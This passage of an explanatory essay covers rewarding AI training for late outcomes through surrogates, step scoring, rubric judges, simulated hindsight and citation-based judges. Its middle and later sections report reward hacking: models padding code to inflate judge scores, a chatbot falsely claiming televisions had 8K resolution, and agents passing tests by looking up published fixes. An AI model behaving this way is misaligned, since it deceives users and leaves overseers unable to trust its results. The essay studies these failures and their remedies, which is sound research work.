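The company couldn't have found the problem in its data before customers started leaving. Athey and colleagues prove that their conditions have no testable implications when one dataset contains the treatments and another contains the outcomes. They suggest using several early signals, because a treatment is less likely to bypass all of them. For example, a clickbait advertisement raises clicks but not purchases, and measuring how long people spend on the seller's website would help expose it. The support company could also track whether the customer writes again about the same problem, though this signal would become unreliable if the model learned to make writing again difficult.

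It is also safer to reward the predicted outcome than the signal itself. *On the role of surrogates in the efficient estimation of treatment effects* (2020) describes the *surrogate paradox*, in which a treatment raises a signal that is good for the outcome but still makes the outcome worse. Suppose 50% of customers stay if they get no follow-up messages, 70% if they get one a week and 40% if they get five. Rewarding each message would lead a model to send five a week instead of one and lose customers, even though a prediction of how many will stay would have shown that loss.

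*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) found a similar difference in real data. After the first month, estimates from a surrogate index were indistinguishable from those based on 18 months of actual revenue. But a policy that directly maximised revenue over the first one to six months did not detectably beat the company's existing policy.

### Proxies that worked before anyone trained on them

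Athey and colleagues tested their method on a job-training programme in California with nine years of results from four places. They set aside Riverside's long-run results and used the other three places to learn how early employment, earnings and welfare payments predict later employment. Using six quarters of early data, they produced estimates close to the programme's real nine-year effect, with standard errors 35% smaller than those from the long-run data.

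Internet companies rely on such predictions constantly because most of their experiments last only weeks. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 platforms and 4 universities. Most participants thought effects rarely change sign between the short and the long run. In 200 tests at Netflix, a decision made after two weeks would have matched one made after two months 95% of the time.

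The exceptions fall mostly into a few groups, including changes to content quality. Facebook switched off its penalties for clickbait and similar material for a random group of users. These users were more active than others after a month but less active after two years. When YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower, watch time fell by 0.5% after three weeks but had risen above the comparison group's by three months.

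This is good evidence that early signals can predict late outcomes, but people mostly designed these treatments for other reasons and then measured the signal. Reinforcement learning searches for whatever raises the signal, and the signal can then stop predicting the outcome. One workshop participant gave the example that activity on day 7 may predict activity on day 60 until a team starts sending notifications every seven days. In SMB Bench, training on a daily score for onion orders raised that score while the value of the business fell.

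### Scoring the steps

A *process reward model* is a second model that scores the intermediate steps of a run. It could reward a good early decision in a long proof or a large software change long before the final result. DeepSeek tried this early in developing R1 and gave it up. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) reports that DeepSeek's researchers found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to judge whether a given step was correct. They also concluded that a model-based process reward inevitably leads to reward hacking, and the reward model would have needed its own retraining pipeline.

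*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) warns that rewards from models become easier to exploit as training goes on. DeepSeek therefore used fixed rules to reward reasoning and, as *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes, added learned preference rewards only in the last of R1's four stages.

Later results weaken some of these objections. Rahman and colleagues trained a small model on human labels for individual steps, and it was good enough to choose between other agents' runs, so judging steps is at least feasible. But those agents weren't being trained to maximize its scores, so the result doesn't address reward hacking.

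Step-level feedback is more trustworthy when it comes from a formal checker. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) rewards a model using a program verifier, which checks whether code is correct. The verifier's output includes reasons for the result, which makes partial rewards possible. A separate integrity audit can overrule the verifier, presumably because a model could pass the verifier by proving something easier than the task required. Success on DafnyBench, a test of verified programming, rose from 66.1% to 93.5%, and the model also improved in a proof language it had never seen. Few decisions with late outcomes have a formal specification, so this method mainly helps with step delay.

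Developers can also limit how much a learned reward matters. In *Hybrid Reinforcement*, Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) measured the errors of rule-based checkers and reward models on 750 answers to hard-to-grade maths problems. One strict rule-based checker accepted only 10.1% of the correct answers but almost no wrong ones. A reward model at its most lenient setting accepted 91.7% of the correct answers and 46.4% of the wrong ones.

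In the paper's method, HERO, the rule sets which band an answer's score falls into, and the reward model sets where it falls within that band. With a band width of 0.1 either way, answers that fail the rule score between −0.1 and 0.1, and answers that pass score between 0.9 and 1.1, so the reward model can never lift a failing answer above a passing one. A 4-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 66.3 on hard-to-grade maths, compared with 57.1 with the rule alone and 54.6 with the reward model alone.

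HERO can also learn from groups in which every run fails the rule, which ordinary GRPO cannot. In these groups, the reward model alone sets the direction of training. If the program then divides reward differences by the group's standard deviation, differences of a few hundredths become as large as those in other groups, so the narrow band offers little protection where the model is weakest.

### Rubrics and model judges

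*The Verification Horizon* (2026), from the team behind Alibaba's Qwen models, argues that a good check must be *scalable* (practical to run at training scale), *faithful* (close to what the user wanted) and *robust* (still right when a model trains against it). Most checks have only two of these properties. Unit tests are scalable and fairly robust but cover little of what users want. Model judges are scalable and can be faithful, but a model learns to exploit them as it improves. Expert reviewers are faithful and robust but far too slow and expensive to grade 25,000 runs per training step.

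A *rubric* makes a model judge more consistent by splitting its verdict into a list of specific questions. The Qwen team wrote rubrics averaging 25.9 items for 671 web-design tasks and had model judges score pages made by eight models. The judges ranked the eight models much as people did, with a rank correlation between 0.81 and 0.91, but matched the human verdict in only 34% to 41% of about 15,700 individual comparisons. Ties may explain part of the disagreement, but it is still a concern for training because GRPO compares individual runs by one model, and a judge that is right only on average doesn't help with those comparisons.

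Judges that read the code and looked at screenshots were also easy to exploit. Models learned to raise their scores by writing longer and longer styling code and scripts. The team then built a judge that plans a series of clicks and keystrokes, carries them out in a real browser and scores recordings of the results. Training with this judge gave better test results, and code length stayed stable. In a simpler use, the team fine-tuned a model on the attempt the judge scored highest out of every four, which raised the model's score in a human evaluation from 78 to 84.

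For similar reasons, a judge should look at what an agent did, not at its account of it. A reward based on a logged summary can credit work that never happened, so the Polar system described in *Autonomous Research Agents* reconstructs the real run.

The Qwen team also used people's next messages as a signal. It collected 125,528 coding sessions by senior engineers at the company and had a model label how each user reacted to each reply. After the opening requests, 20.0% of reactions were negative and only 3.5% positive, since satisfied users mostly moved on to the next task. Training on these reactions raised the score on one private benchmark by 13.3 points. The engineers could often see whether the code worked before they replied, so their reactions are better evidence than a thumbs-up for a pleasant answer. But the engineers couldn't see how the code would hold up a year later.

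### Simulated hindsight

An evaluator could forecast late consequences by simulating them. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) addresses the problem that a chatbot can raise its ratings by making users too optimistic. In its method, *reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation*, a second model simulates what happens after the user acts on the chatbot's advice, and the evaluator gives a rating only after seeing the simulated outcome.

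In their main test, a shopper needs a product with a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and has to ask a chatbot which of three options has it. Only the chatbot can see the full specifications. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the shopper and simulated the outcomes, and the researchers collected 10,000 training comparisons for each type of advice. The shopper's *true utility* is 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying something without the feature. For buying something with the feature, it is the lowest price among the options that have it, divided by the price paid.

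With immediate ratings, satisfaction rose during training while true utility fell below zero. One chatbot claimed two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. The researchers then had 200 people use chatbots trained in each way.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating right after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
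| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The ratings right after the conversation are almost identical, so immediate feedback couldn't tell the misleading chatbot from the useful one.

The method works because the chatbot's words influence what the shopper expects but not what the simulation shows. Liang and colleagues argue that the simulation can therefore contain errors without giving the chatbot an incentive to deceive anyone. But a model could still learn to recommend whatever the simulator overrates. There was little risk of this in the shop, where the outcome depended on a table of product features. A simulator of a five-year research programme would have to predict which ideas work, and training would reward the model for finding the ideas that the simulator overrated most.

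### Citations as a reward for research ideas

Citations are a public record of how people later received a scientific paper. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) used them to train a judge, which then rewarded new ideas. They built 720,341 pairs of papers, each pair from the same field and period, with one paper cited much more than the other. The judge reads the titles and abstracts of both papers and gets a reward of 1 for picking the more cited one.

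In tests, an answer counted only if the judge picked the same paper when the order of the two papers was reversed. Training raised the accuracy of a 30-billion-parameter model from 69.7% to 82.7%, slightly above GPT-5.4's 81.6%. On papers from 2025, which came after the period covered by the training data, accuracy rose from 71.7% to 83.1%. Training still added 8 to 12 points on pairs matched by author and institution or by topic, so the judge hadn't simply learned which laboratories and subjects are popular.

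The researchers then trained a second model to read a paper and propose a follow-up. The judge compared each idea in a group with all the others, and the idea's reward was the share of comparisons it won, so an idea that beat five of seven others earned 0.71. After training, a panel of three language models preferred the new ideas to the untrained model's 81.5% of the time. Training against a judge that had never learned from citations gave 73.0%, so most of the gain didn't depend on them.

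Language models are doubtful judges of research ideas. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked 6,749 scientists to rate hypotheses that models had generated from puzzles in the scientists' own papers. Nobody tested the hypotheses. No model judge's ratings correlated above 0.35 with the scientists' ratings. The model judges also rated the AI hypotheses as more novel than the scientists' own, in one case by 6.67 to 4.36 on a nine-point scale, but the scientists' ratings did not support this.

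Bao and colleagues trained a model on the scientists' preferences, and it predicted them better than the reviewers agreed with one another. But those preferences were biased toward hypotheses that resembled the scientists' own work, which they were more willing to pursue. The scientists also cared more about whether a hypothesis was likely to be true than whether it was new. A model trained to please them would probably become more cautious.

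Citation counts depend not only on merit but also on how many people work in a field, how well known the authors and the journal are, and how easily others can use the work. A dataset can collect thousands of citations without changing anyone's mind, and researchers cite some papers mainly to correct them. For recent papers, the count is itself only an early signal of lasting influence. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that some important work goes unnoticed at first, and such work would count as a failure in their training data.

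Using the judge as a reward creates another problem. The papers in the training data described completed research, so an impressive abstract was usually backed by results. A model that writes only a title and an abstract can make them more impressive without making the idea more likely to work.

### Journal decisions

In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) trained models on where papers were published instead of on citations, which they criticise for building up over years and partly reflecting prestige and networks. They sorted journals in eight social sciences into four tiers. The models had to predict each paper's tier from a short pitch that gave its research question and theory but no methods, results or names. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. The accuracy of the best model in each field ranged from 55.0%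 in public administration to 85.5% in psychology.

In management research, the best model scored 59.2%. A panel of 48 journal editors and board members scored 41.6% by majority vote, excluding pitches where they tied, and 11 leading AI models averaged 31.1%. The best model had trained on 4,479 examples of the same label used in the test, and it predicted what journals had accepted, not what turned out to be true or useful. Its higher score therefore doesn't show that a small model judges ideas better than an editor.

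Acceptance also depends on how well the authors carried out the study, whether the results were striking, how they wrote it up and whether the topic suited the journal that year. The pitches left most of this out, so the labels partly reflect information the model didn't have. Reviewers also add a lot of noise. Gong and colleagues cite an analysis of 48 studies in which agreement between reviewers was only slightly better than chance. They argue that journals' decisions still carry a signal because there are thousands of them in each field.

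In management, their model trained by reinforcement learning to reason before answering scored 40.3%, while the models that learned the labels from examples scored between 55.0% and 59.2%. The comparison covers only one field and one reinforcement-learning set-up. Still, developers who have a store of late outcomes can train models on them without turning them into rewards.

### Noticing that a proxy has stopped working

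Developers can't tell from a rising reward whether a proxy is failing, because exploiting the proxy raises the reward too. They need a second measure that the model doesn't train on. In one of the Qwen team's experiments, a model kept passing software tests at a high rate while a growing share of its successes came from shortcuts, such as looking up the published fix. When the researchers counted shortcut solutions as failures, the model's performance fell sharply late in training.

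Checking which behaviours go with success can reveal flaws in the reward. In an earlier set of runs, the model passed 60.0% of tasks overall but 72.3% of those in which it retrieved an existing solution. The team built a monitor that penalises such shortcuts and had an AI reviewer search new runs for others to add to the monitor's list. Across three benchmarks, successes that relied on known shortcuts fell from 28.57% of runs to 0.56%, and other successes rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. The same monitor classified the successes, so any that relied on a shortcut it missed were counted in the second group.

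Proxies can also go out of date without anyone exploiting them. When Gong and colleagues trained a model on journal decisions from 2015 to 2020, it scored 46.7% on recent papers, while a model trained on recent decisions scored 58.3%. The model trained on older decisions put about 50% too many papers in the top tier, probably because journals had become more selective.

For late outcomes, the second measure has to include some of the outcomes themselves. The experts in Sigerson and colleagues' workshop agreed that validating a surrogate requires at least a few long-running experiments. The support company could follow a random sample of 100 customers for the full year. If the prediction of 80% is right, about 80 will stay, with a standard error of 4, so a true rate of 40% would be obvious. Detecting a drop to 75% at two standard errors would require about 256 customers.

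Old experiments are a poor substitute for this sample because companies usually end tests with very large effects early, especially when the effects are harmful. They therefore have the least long-run evidence about the kind of drastic change that reinforcement learning can produce. The company has to draw the sample from customers served by the newly trained model, and wait for a new sample after each major change in the model's behaviour. For decisions whose outcomes take five years to appear, a developer that started following today's models would get its first complete check at the end of 2031.
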